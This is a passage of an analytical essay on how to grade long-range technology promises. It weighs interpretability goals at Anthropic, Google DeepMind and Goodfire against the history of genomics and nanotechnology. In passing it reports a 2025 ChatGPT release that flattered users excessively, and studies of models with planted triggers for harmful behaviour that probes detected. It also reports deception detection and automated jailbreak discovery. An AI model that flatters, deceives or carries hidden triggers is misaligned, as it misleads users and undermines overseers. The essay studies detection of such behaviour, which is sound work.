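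The team's account of its own mistakes is the strongest evidence that it learned from them. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would turn any activation into something people could interpret. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. Their scores improved, but they could not say what a smaller error meant for the tool's usefulness. By their account, they learned little about their main question in the six months after Anthropic's first SAE results. They had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and their experiments mostly contradicted this. The new plan addresses the reliance on reconstruction scores by asking researchers to choose a task on which they can see whether a method helps.

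It was also an open retreat from the original aim. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they could not rule out that time and investment would change this. They added that they did not much mind what their broader work was called. But the name matters a good deal for a record of promises, as it did when the meaning of nanotechnology changed, because a success achieved by rewording a prompt is no evidence that Amodei's scan is getting closer.

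Readers of the post disagreed about whether the team had drawn the right lesson. One argued that asking how research will pay off within ten years drives people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. A long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for the candour ("Most people pivot quietly") but thought the community should have expected the outcome.

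The Newton argument is hard to assess because people could use it to excuse almost any slow programme. One useful way to test it is to see whether researchers who stayed with ambitious work overcome an obstacle that discouraged Nanda's team, such as the error SAEs introduce when reconstructing activations. If these researchers succeed, Nanda's team probably gave up on ambitious work too early.

At least one researcher has instead become more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In October 2026 Cammarata published a 26,000-word post arguing that researchers had misread structures that looked hopelessly tangled. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes one example, a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded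 to both cars and cats. Cammarata concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

Some researchers were thrilled, and one called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata did cite an observation that changed his mind, so his revision looks like learning. How much that observation should change other people's minds depends on whether the new interpretation lets researchers predict what large language models will do.

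### Anthropic's roadmap goal

Anthropic made a more specific promise in 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety framework, says the company will openly grade itself against these goals, though they are "not hard commitments".

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The target date was October 1. Much of the goal concerned the document itself and checks on training data. But *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic's archive of former goals, shows that it also covered interpretability. The company would aim to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which examine a model's tendencies, in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

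This was a much smaller promise than the 2027 goal, because one useful finding might satisfy it even if most problems went undetected. Anthropic had "high confidence" in the other parts of the goal but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts. It warned that interpretability work on new models might not be finished before their release.

The wording usefully specifies the comparison. It does not define how much signal is "meaningful", but a test would have been easy to add. For example, two teams could assess the same model, one with interpretability tools and one without. The goal would be met if the team with the tools reached at least one important conclusion that the other missed and that later evidence confirmed.

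The company reworded the goal on July 10, but only to clarify when it would update the public constitution. The sentence on interpretability stayed the same, so this edit does not belong in a log of interpretability promises.

On October 19 Anthropic reported on the goal and retired it. Interpretability had become "an important part of our overall alignment assessment methodology", and evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, which describe the company's tests of each new model. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic use the tools. It does not answer the question in the original goal, because evidence can appear in a system card without adding anything to what behavioural tests had already shown. The report also gave no detection rate, so it does little to help judge the 2027 goal.

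Another goal on the same page is reported more clearly. Anthropic had promised an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Across 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. This was the comparison the company had promised, though one can argue about whether it was the right one.

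Anthropic was candid about other parts of the constitution goal. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped its routine check of training data after learning that the check found nothing existing reviews had missed, which is a good reason to revise a plan. The company gave a vaguer reason for retiring the whole goal, saying it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment.

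Anthropic gave up a dated public target less than three weeks after the deadline, and the roadmap it published that day (Anthropic, 2026) has no dated replacement under alignment. The company does not seem to have retreated from using interpretability, though. In the roadmap it still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures it expects to have in place once AI can automate the work of large research teams. It also says it will try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute". Staff and board members see an unredacted version of the roadmap, so they can judge better than outsiders whether the company could have met the target as originally worded.

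### The December 2026 priorities update

Lindsey attributed the Anthropic team's shift largely to need, citing the recent incidents and the declining value of models' written reasoning. The team now focuses on monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

I find this explanation plausible, but other explanations also fit the dates. Lindsey dates the shift to "the past year" and cites results from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced on November 9, 2026. Those results may have confirmed a worry the team already had, but they came too late to have started the shift. Google DeepMind's researchers had moved away from a very similar agenda a year earlier, partly out of disappointment. Anthropic's team may have been disappointed too, and if so, urgent new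 work would have given them a welcome reason to move on.

The need could be real in either case. A funder trying to decide between the two explanations should ask how many people still work on breaking networks into interpretable parts, how that number changed month by month, and what results the team had expected from that work by the end of 2026. The funder could also ask what the team would do if written reasoning became easy to monitor again, since a team that had moved only because of need should want to go back.

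The update also contains a new promise of work that affects safety within 6 to 18 months of December 3, 2026, so results should appear between June 2027 and June 2028. A simple test would be whether, by June 3, 2028, Anthropic can show an outsider evidence that this research changed a specific decision to release, retrain or restrict a model.

A log of the revisions might look like this:

| Date | Earlier position | Later position | What to check next |
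|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | Google DeepMind's team aims for near-complete reverse-engineering | It works on specific safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks | Whether other groups overcome the obstacles it named |
| October 2026 | Cammarata is pessimistic about detailed understanding | Cammarata thinks researchers misread structures that people can understand | Whether the new reading predicts how language models behave |
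| October 19, 2026 | Anthropic aims for interpretability to add signal beyond behavioural tests by October 1 | It reports wide use, retires the goal and sets no new date | Whether a new goal keeps the comparison with behavioural tests |
| December 3, 2026 | Anthropic's team focuses mainly on full understanding | It focuses more on uses expected immediately or within 6 to 18 months | Staffing of the long-term work, and decisions that changed by June 2028 |

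The log should include a saved copy of each original page. Anthropic keeps its former goals in a public archive, but others may edit or delete what they wrote.

### Who makes the promises and what they gain

Amodei is open about his commercial interest. In the essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to "create a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a high value on explaining decisions. Mortgage lending is an example, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. He also advertised jobs on Anthropic's team and mentioned that the company was investing in interpretability startups.

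The company has since gained another reason to want the public to think well of its safety work. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, it began a roadshow for its planned stock market listing on November 10, 2026. In a roadshow, executives present the company to potential investors.

None of this makes the promises false. A company that hopes to sell explanations has a strong reason to find out whether they work, because its customers may notice if they don't. But a bank that buys explanations of loan decisions won't test whether the same tools can detect deception. Strong sales would therefore be evidence for Anthropic's commercial plan but only weak evidence for the 2027 goal.

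Amodei also had policy aims in writing the essay. He argues for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to mature. He opposes requiring companies to scan their models, at least for now, because he thinks nobody yet knows what such a law should require. His objection is reasonable, though it also suits his company, which would have to comply.

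Goodfire depends on interpretability far more than Anthropic does. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* promises tools that will let developers find problems in a model, trace them to their causes and make precise repairs. The company also hopes to extract new scientific ideas from specialised models, such as one trained on genomes. It admits that "success is not guaranteed" and that the timeline is uncertain. This is honest, but without a date readers cannot judge whether the work is behind schedule.

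A funder could supply the missing details using one of Goodfire's examples. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, although expert testers had felt beforehand that something was off. Suppose two teams receive ten unreleased models, each with a similarly vague complaint from testers, and only one team has Goodfire's tools. By an agreed date, that team should find the cause in more cases than the other, without spending more, and repair it without making the model worse at other things.

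In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire in recent months about a possible acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This shows that a well-informed prospective buyer took the research seriously, but Altman may have wanted the people, or tools for building better products, as much as safer models. The terms and outcome of such talks matter for the record because shareholders who hope to sell a company gain from optimism about its field, whereas a company with a contract has to deliver something its partner can use.

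Anthropic and Goodfire agree about a good deal, but they should not be counted as two independent sources. Goodfire adopts Amodei's picture of a race and thanks Anthropic's Chris Olah for comments on a draft. Amodei thanks Tom McGrath, whom Goodfire also credits with important insights for its essay.

Besides preferring a rival approach, Nanda's team has an interest in promoting it, because work on immediate problems is probably easier to defend inside a large company. Its account of its failures with SAEs still deserves more weight than its enthusiasm for what came next, because the failures were embarrassing to admit.

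Before running any of these tests, a funder should show the wording to someone who made the promise and to a sceptic such as Potts or Hilton, and ask each what result would change their mind. It is better to learn beforehand whether the sceptic would dismiss 15 detections out of 20, or whether the person who made the promise would dismiss a result of only 5.

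## Genomics: medical promises that arrived late and in other forms

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, about 3 billion chemical letters. It ran from 1990 to 2003, and its supporters said it would transform medicine. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), made that promise in unusual detail in a lecture to Massachusetts doctors. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) describes a hypothetical patient's visit to the doctor in 2010, including test results.

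### The patient of 2010

The patient, John, is a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests for preventable illnesses and turns down 10 for illnesses that doctors don't know how to prevent. The results arrive within a week. John has a 70% lifetime risk of coronary artery disease, 2.5 times the usual risk, and a 40% risk of lung cancer, six times the usual. His risks of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease are lower than average.

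John's doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his risk of heart disease down to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45. The lung cancer result frightens John into giving up smoking.

Collins labelled three of the genes in John's results hypothetical. He was betting that researchers would find inherited variants that raised the risk of common diseases several times over, and that doctors would know what to do about them.

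The lecture also contained a good reason for doubt. Hereditary hemochromatosis, a build-up of iron that damages the liver and heart, affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent. A single mutation accounts for most cases, and doctors can treat the condition by removing blood, so it looked ideal for genetic screening. But many people with the mutation never become ill, and Collins wanted more research before anyone tested whole populations.

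He was also cautious about new drugs and gene therapies. He called them the real payoff of genetic research but said they would generally need many more years of work.

The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replied that there was little investment in the studies needed to make John's visit possible by 2010. Collins remained optimistic. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, he and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so".

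### How Collins graded the predictions

By 2010 Collins headed the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he reprinted six predictions he had made about ten years earlier. He had expected predictive tests for a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and many primary-care doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine. He had also expected genetic testing of embryos to be widely available, the United States to ban genetic discrimination, and access to genetic medicine to remain unequal. He judged that all six had come true, with some caveats.

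These predictions were much easier to fulfill than the story of John. A test can be available without telling patients anything useful, and unequal access to a new kind of medicine was almost certain. In the same article, Collins called the effects on clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. A critic and a supporter could both quote him accurately, so grading the predictions fairly requires both the 1999 text and the later list.

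Collins also pushed back the date, and now expected most of the revolution in the next 10 to 20 years, according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* (2010). In *A genome story*, a commentary for the same anniversary, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes", which left the forecast without a firm deadline. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) revisited the 1999 lecture and concluded that its predictions had still not come true.

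| Promise | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A complete human sequence | 2005, later brought forward to 2003 | Finished in 2003 |
| A genome for under $1,000 | 2013 to 2015, as Collins forecast in 2010 | Just under $1,000 in November 2019, by NHGRI's count |
| Genetic tests that guide prevention of common diseases | 2010 | Tests existed, but early ones added little to ordinary risk factors |
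| Drugs chosen by a patient's genes | 2010 | Accurate prediction of response for more than a dozen drugs |
| New drugs based on knowledge of genes | None, only "many more years" | Important successes from 2012 onwards for cystic fibrosis and from 2015 for cholesterol |

The project did best on the tasks its managers controlled. New drugs, for which Collins gave no date, eventually helped patients more than the tests at the centre of John's visit.

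### Sequencing became cheap first

The project finished two years early. According to NHGRI, the American share cost about $2.7 billion against a planned $3 billion, and the first sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, trace the budget back to a 1985 workshop, where the expected cost was about $100 million, a figure planners raised thirtyfold before the work began.

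Wetterstrand and LoTempio also give NHGRI's cost estimates for each later genome. The estimate was $95.3 million in September 2001, $7.1 million in October 2007 and $46,774 in January 2010, after laboratories had switched to a new generation of machines. By May 2022 it was $562. The cost had fallen about 170,000-fold in under 21 years. If it had halved every two years, the pace usually associated with computer chips, it would have fallen only about 1,300-fold.

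These NHGRI figures include labour, machines, chemicals and initial data processing, but not the later analysis that identifies and interprets a person's variants. Doctors need that analysis to give advice, so the curve shows how cheaply laboratories could produce a sequence but does not measure its medical value.

Cheaper technology made research much faster. Collins's laboratory and several others spent an estimated $50 million searching for the cystic fibrosis gene, which they found in 1989. By 2010, Collins wrote, a good graduate student with the right DNA samples could do the same work in a few days. But treating the disease still took much more work after the gene was found.

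### Why early risk scores added so little

Researchers looked for the variants behind common diseases by comparing the DNA of many people with and without each disease. They checked hundreds of thousands of positions where people often differ, looking for variants that were more common among the sick. These genome-wide association studies produced long lists of variants, and the natural next step was to add up the ones each person carried into a score.

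Paynter and colleagues published a test of such a score in February 2010, the year of John's imaginary visit. In *Association between a literature-based genetic risk score and cardiovascular events in women*, they collected 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease or its risk factors. They followed 19,313 initially healthy white American women for a median of 12.3 years and scored each woman by how many of the risky versions she carried. During follow-up, 777 of the women had a heart attack or stroke, had a procedure to reopen an artery, or died of cardiovascular disease.

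The score, which combined 101 genetic measurements, contained some information about risk. When the researchers accounted only for age, the third of women with the lowest scores had a ten-year risk of 3%, compared with 3.7% for the third with the highest. Once they included ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, the score did not improve their predictions at all. The women's own reports of heart disease in their families, which cost nothing to ask for, still helped.

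This can happen even when the link between a variant and a disease is certain. Suppose 50% of people who develop a disease carry a variant, compared with 45% of people who don't. A study with 100,000 people in each group would leave no serious doubt that the difference was real. But if 10% of people develop the disease, the risk is about 11% for carriers and 9% for everyone else. Few doctors would treat two patients differently because of that gap.

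*Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* describes a score based on nine variants that affect cholesterol. For one of them, chance alone would produce evidence as strong as that observed about once in 10^29 tries. The usual measure of prediction here is the probability that a person who later has a heart attack or similar event scores higher than a person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the variants left this probability unchanged at 0.80.

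Using more genetic variants did not quickly lead to much better predictions of disease. *Marginal role for 53 common genetic variants in cardiovascular disease prediction* (2016) reports on 11,851 people in seven studies. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, a standard risk formula identified 11.9% of those who went on to have a cardiovascular event. Adding the 53 variants raised this to 12.0%. In the most favourable estimate, testing only people already at moderate risk, and giving statins to those whose genetic results moved them above a cut-off, might prevent one extra event for every 462 people screened.

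Researchers have since built scores from millions of variants, and the best ones identify a minority of people with about three times the usual risk of heart disease. These scores are closer to what Collins had in mind, but whether they improve care still depends on what a doctor would have done without them. John's doctor already knew about the cigarettes, the cholesterol and the father's early death, which were reason enough to act. Even the colonoscopy plan adds less now, because since 2021 a US expert panel has recommended that everyone start bowel cancer screening at 45.

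### Matching drugs to patients

Pharmacogenetics uses a patient's genes to predict how well a drug will work or whether it will cause harm. One example in the 1999 lecture was tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Collins wrote that patients with the APOE4 gene variant were less likely to benefit from it, and that this finding would encourage new drugs designed for those patients.

Most Alzheimer's specialists came to see little value in that finding. Hedgecoe (2006), in *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science*, traced it through the scientific literature after its first report in 1995. Review articles, mostly written by people outside the specialty, kept citing it because it was a convenient example of personalised medicine. Some supporters believed that commercial interests had hidden its worth. Hedgecoe's study shows how a weak result can gain influence as it moves away from the people best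 able to judge it. A funder who counted citations would have seen growing support for the field, even though much of it came from repeated use of the same doubtful example.

The promise shaped work on pharmacogenetics when there were still few products to sell. Hedgecoe and Martin, in *The Drugs Don't Work* (2003), describe two competing visions of the technology and find them built into research agendas, experimental tools, the structure of the industry and debates about ethics. The choice between visions had practical consequences, because a company needs different research to design new drugs for genetic subgroups than to find the patients who respond best to a drug it already has.

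By 2010, Collins could cite accurate predictions of response to more than a dozen drugs, and genetic tests that showed whether some women with breast cancer needed chemotherapy. Cancer was the strongest area, because a drug such as trastuzumab targets a specific abnormality in the tumour. These were successes, but they fell far short of the routine prescribing he had imagined for a healthy 23-year-old.

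### What the promises did with other people's money

The Icelandic company deCODE Genetics planned to combine genetic data and medical records from the country's whole population to find the causes of disease. In *Promising Genomics*, Fortun investigates how the company became one of the wealthiest and most scandalous in genomics. Investors put in money well before there was any medicine, because they were buying a share of what the company might discover.

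Ordinary Icelanders were among them. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003), which draws partly on Fortun's earlier work, recounts that supporters of the plan offered the prospect of privileged access to new drugs and a share of the profits. The government pressed for citizens to be able to buy shares on an unregulated market, and many invested large sums. After the company listed on the stock exchange, its shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and many early shareholders lost their money, but its research continued, and the drugmaker Amgen bought the company in 2012 for $415 million.

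The harm to patients was different. Brown quotes people with Parkinson's disease who had repeatedly read about breakthroughs and then heard nothing more. One suggested telling the public about a treatment only when it was 12 to 18 months from use.

Governments also made policy on the assumption that biotechnology was transforming medicine. Nightingale and Martin, in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), checked this assumption against several indicators and found that a range of outputs had not kept up with the growth in research spending. They saw slow, incremental change, as with earlier technologies. Hopkins and colleagues (2007) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study with the same main title, and warned that the idea of a revolution led policymakers to overestimate the speed and extent of change.

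Figures for the whole drug industry are consistent with this. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Most of that decline came before the human genome was sequenced, so genomics did not cause it, but faster gene discovery had not reversed it by 2010. The number has recovered modestly since then, partly because more drugs have been approved for rare diseases, which each have fewer patients.

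These authors could make their case without showing that biotechnology was useless. A government that expects new industries within ten years may neglect the hospitals, trials and training that a slower technology needs, and may then cut funding just as the first drugs arrive.

### The drugs that did arrive

Cystic fibrosis shows how long that can take. Mutations in one gene damage a protein that moves chloride in and out of cells, which leaves thick mucus in the lungs. In 1999 Collins mentioned trials of sodium phenylbutyrate, an existing drug that seemed to help the protein reach its proper place. It never became a standard treatment. US regulators approved the first drug to correct the protein's function, ivacaftor, in January 2012, 23 years after researchers discovered the gene. It initially suited only about 4% of patients, whose protein reached the cell surface but did not open properly.

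In October 2019 regulators approved Trikafta, a three-drug combination that works for the most common cystic fibrosis mutation, which about 90% of patients have in at least one copy. In the main trial, lung function after 24 weeks was about 14 percentage points better than with a placebo, a large gain for a disease that steadily destroys the lungs. In 1999, or even in 2010, someone judging the discovery of the gene would have called it a medical disappointment.

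The drugs that block PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, came more quickly. In 2003 researchers studying French families with very high cholesterol found mutations that made the protein overactive. Others then studied people born with a faulty copy of the gene. In one American study, Black participants with such a copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. This was close to a natural trial of the drug, since these people had lived with less of the protein all their lives without apparent harm. US regulators approved two antibodies against PCSK9 in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients, one of them cut LDL cholesterol by 59% and reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15% over about two years.

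*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls the PCSK9 success an outlier, so generalising from that case would be a mistake. The best broader evidence comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024), which matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with records of genetic links. Drug programmes whose target had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene.

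Much of this support was discovered only after companies had chosen their targets. The 2.6 figure therefore shows that genetics can distinguish good targets from bad ones, but not that it guided those choices. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether earlier evidence predicted later success and found that it did for single-gene diseases. Outsiders have had trouble checking the figure because it depends on a commercial database. The software package described in *ct-validation* (2026) is designed to solve this problem with public data.

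When the genetic discovery did come before the drug programme, the first trial began an average of 13 years after the discovery and approval came after 21, according to figures cited by Minikel and colleagues. These programmes mostly concerned single-gene diseases. In type 2 diabetes, drugs on the market act on 4 of the 19 genes known from single-gene forms of the disease. They act on 5 of the 217 genes that association studies had found before 2020, including those same 4, and on 2 of the 645 found since.

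Small genetic effects can still be useful for finding drugs. Minikel and colleagues found that the size of a variant's effect made no significant difference to a drug's chances of success. A common variant may change a protein only slightly, whereas a drug can block it almost completely. Statins, the standard example, lower cholesterol a great deal by acting on a protein whose common variants have only small effects. Small effects were a serious problem for predicting John's future, but less of a problem for choosing a drug target, where identifying the right gene mattered more.

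### Gene-based medicine in 2025 and 2026

The most impressive recent treatments are also for diseases with one clear cause. In December 2023 US regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle cell disease, which is caused by a change to a single letter of DNA. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The team took about six months to make the treatment, an edit designed for one of his mutations. His condition improved, though one case cannot show how well the approach will work for others or who will pay for it.

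Sequencing is still getting cheaper. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024, since updated) reports that in February 2026 Element Biosciences introduced a laboratory machine that the company says can deliver a high-quality genome for $100. In the same month, Ultima Genomics launched a rival machine that can process 60,000 genomes a year. The costs of labour, data management and analysis may not fall as fast, so there is still a gap between reading a genome and using it.

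The lesson from genomics is narrow. Reading DNA became cheap long before it helped most patients, and the largest early benefits came where researchers could identify a single cause with a large effect. Even then, knowing the cause did not guarantee a quick cure, as in cystic fibrosis.

### Features, genes and where the comparison fails

Interpretability has a similar gap between measuring something and being able to use it. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet resemble the long lists of variants from association studies. Even if a large sample proves that a feature is more active on average when a model is being deceptive, the feature may still miss most deceptive answers or set off constant false alarms. To apply Paynter's comparison here, a funder should ask how much the internal measurement improves on the model's written reasoning, which corresponds to family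 history.

Single-gene diseases also have a counterpart in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, where researchers trained the harmful behaviour to depend on one trigger and probes detected it almost perfectly. If a tendency to deceive comes instead from many small influences that vary with the situation, it will be more like heart disease, and success with planted triggers will be a poor guide to detecting it. Nobody yet knows which is more common in the models that companies release. There may also be false alarms, as with hemochromatosis, if a model has internal machinery for deception but seldom or never uses it.

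Even a feature that predicts badly may be useful for changing behaviour, as the statin example suggests. Interpretability researchers can test this by altering an activation, rerunning the model on thousands of prompts and seeing the result the same day, whereas drug developers need years of trials to learn whether a change helps people and does no harm. The 21-year average is therefore no reason to expect safety tools to take 21 years.

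In other respects, interpretability is harder than genomics. Geneticists knew that DNA had four letters, so they could set an accuracy target of 99.99% and check whether they had met it. Researchers who use SAEs have no agreed list of a model's true features, and two SAEs trained on the same model can break its activity into different features. A model's features may also change when developers train it against a probe, whereas genes don't change in response to a test.

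The human genome changes very little from one generation to the next, so the gene that Collins and others found in 1989 was still the right target 30 years later. But AI companies replace their leading models within months. Interpretability researchers can reuse their methods on a new model, and perhaps some of their findings, but they have to check each time that a feature still exists and does the same thing. If they need three years to turn a discovery about one model into a reliable repair, the company will probably have stopped using that model.

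## Nanotechnology: a promise that changed its meaning

The Human Genome Project was slow to help patients, but its goal was clear and stayed the same. Nanotechnology is harder to judge because the word's meaning had become much broader between the 1980s, when it became famous, and the time governments were spending billions of dollars on it. Supporters who call the field a success and critics who call it a failure may both be right about the nanotechnology they have in mind.

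A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for extremely precise machining, but K. Eric Drexler popularized it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described something far more ambitious.

### Drexler's molecular machines

Drexler proposed "assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. Chemists normally mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a more detailed design, in which tiny arms and conveyors would join molecules into parts and larger machines would join the parts. A desktop factory built this way could make everyday objects as well as more factories. Drexler expected such factories to be very productive, because a moving part a million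 times smaller can work about a million times faster.

In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) recalls that Drexler expected nanotechnology to bring pollution-free manufacturing, near-immortality, and settlements across the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-replicating machines could threaten life on Earth.

### A national programme with a broader definition

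President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Its founding report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), was subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Clinton asked Congress for $495 million for the first year. Federal agencies were already spending about $270 million a year on nanotechnology research, so more than half of the first budget continued existing work. The government has since spent more than $40 billion.

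In a speech at the California Institute of Technology, Clinton gave three examples of what nanotechnology might make possible, none of which needed an assembler: materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. He warned that some goals might take 20 years or more.

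The initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that have new properties because they are so small. This makes scientific sense, since gold particles a few nanometres wide, for example, look red and can speed up reactions that a gold bar cannot. But the definition also covered a lot of work that chemists and materials scientists were already doing. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, pointed out that about fifteen years earlier the same ideas would have been called synthetic chemistry or materials science. By 2004, up to 10% of the research in some disciplines was called nanotechnology.

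Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, called nanotechnology an umbrella term that had gathered existing fields and partly aligned them. The physicist Richard Jones (2011) went further in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience*, arguing that nanotechnology was better thought of as a socio-political project than as a new scientific field.

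A broad label like "nanotechnology" can still be useful. Physicists, chemists and biologists needed many of the same expensive microscopes, and a shared programme could pay for laboratories that all of them used. But it is a mistake to credit the programme with all the research that carries the label.

### The Drexler-Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the subject, but came to believe that assemblers were impossible.

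In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley gave two reasons. An assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and because the fingers are themselves made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger holding it and fail to come off.

Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum's magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*, published in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. His machine would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) show that molecular machinery can do precise chemistry without such fingers.

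Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but asked whether assemblers, like the enzymes we know, would work in water. Living things cannot use those enzymes to make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel, so assemblers that worked in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". For assemblers that worked without water, Drexler needed a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed.

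Drexler replied that the factory would contain no enzymes. Its arms and conveyors would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. Calculations in *Nanosystems* suggested that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work this way. He argued that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one.

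Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley reasonably asked which reactions would work, and Drexler could answer only with theory. Experimenters had used the tip of a microscope to bond single molecules to single atoms, but a factory would need millions of reliable steps. Smalley went too far, though, when he treated the lack of a working plan as a sign that the idea could not work.

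Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Congress ordered a related one that same month, and in 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of such a system. The committee favoured funding experiments to test the theory, but no large government programme followed.

### How the original programme lost its place

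By the time of the letters, so many people were using "nanotechnology" for other work that Drexler had already renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported that US policy excluded molecular manufacturing.

Fear for the field's reputation was part of the reason. Smalley worried that talk of self-copying robots would reduce public support for nanotechnology. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that such robots were possible.

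Yet the exciting version of the promise may have helped raise the money. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's machines, while the industry's representatives had modest aims such as stain-resistant trousers. The magazine was sympathetic to Drexler, and it is hard to know what members of Congress had in mind. But López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, found that two mainstream texts on nanotechnology used storytelling devices from science fiction to connect what was possible then with much larger promises.

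Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, noticed that enthusiasts described the same technologies as both revolutionary and familiar. A broad definition of nanotechnology makes this easy because it covers revolutionary ideas like molecular factories as well as reassuringly familiar products like paint and sunscreen.

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin studied accounts of the dispute and concluded that popular science media had also influenced policy and research agendas by turning a set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable camps. That left little room for a middle course, such as a small grant to test which reactions worked.

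Drexler's programme therefore lost its place in nanotechnology without a decisive experiment against it. A list of past promises should record assemblers as undelivered, since nobody has built a desktop factory of this kind. But we can learn little from them about how often well-funded attempts to build such technology fail, because nobody made a well-funded attempt.

### The trillion-dollar market

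The initiative's best-known economic forecast came from *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, a 2001 report that Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The report predicted a market of $1 trillion a year by about 2015. In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, Roco was more cautious, using information from industry to estimate that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion in products.

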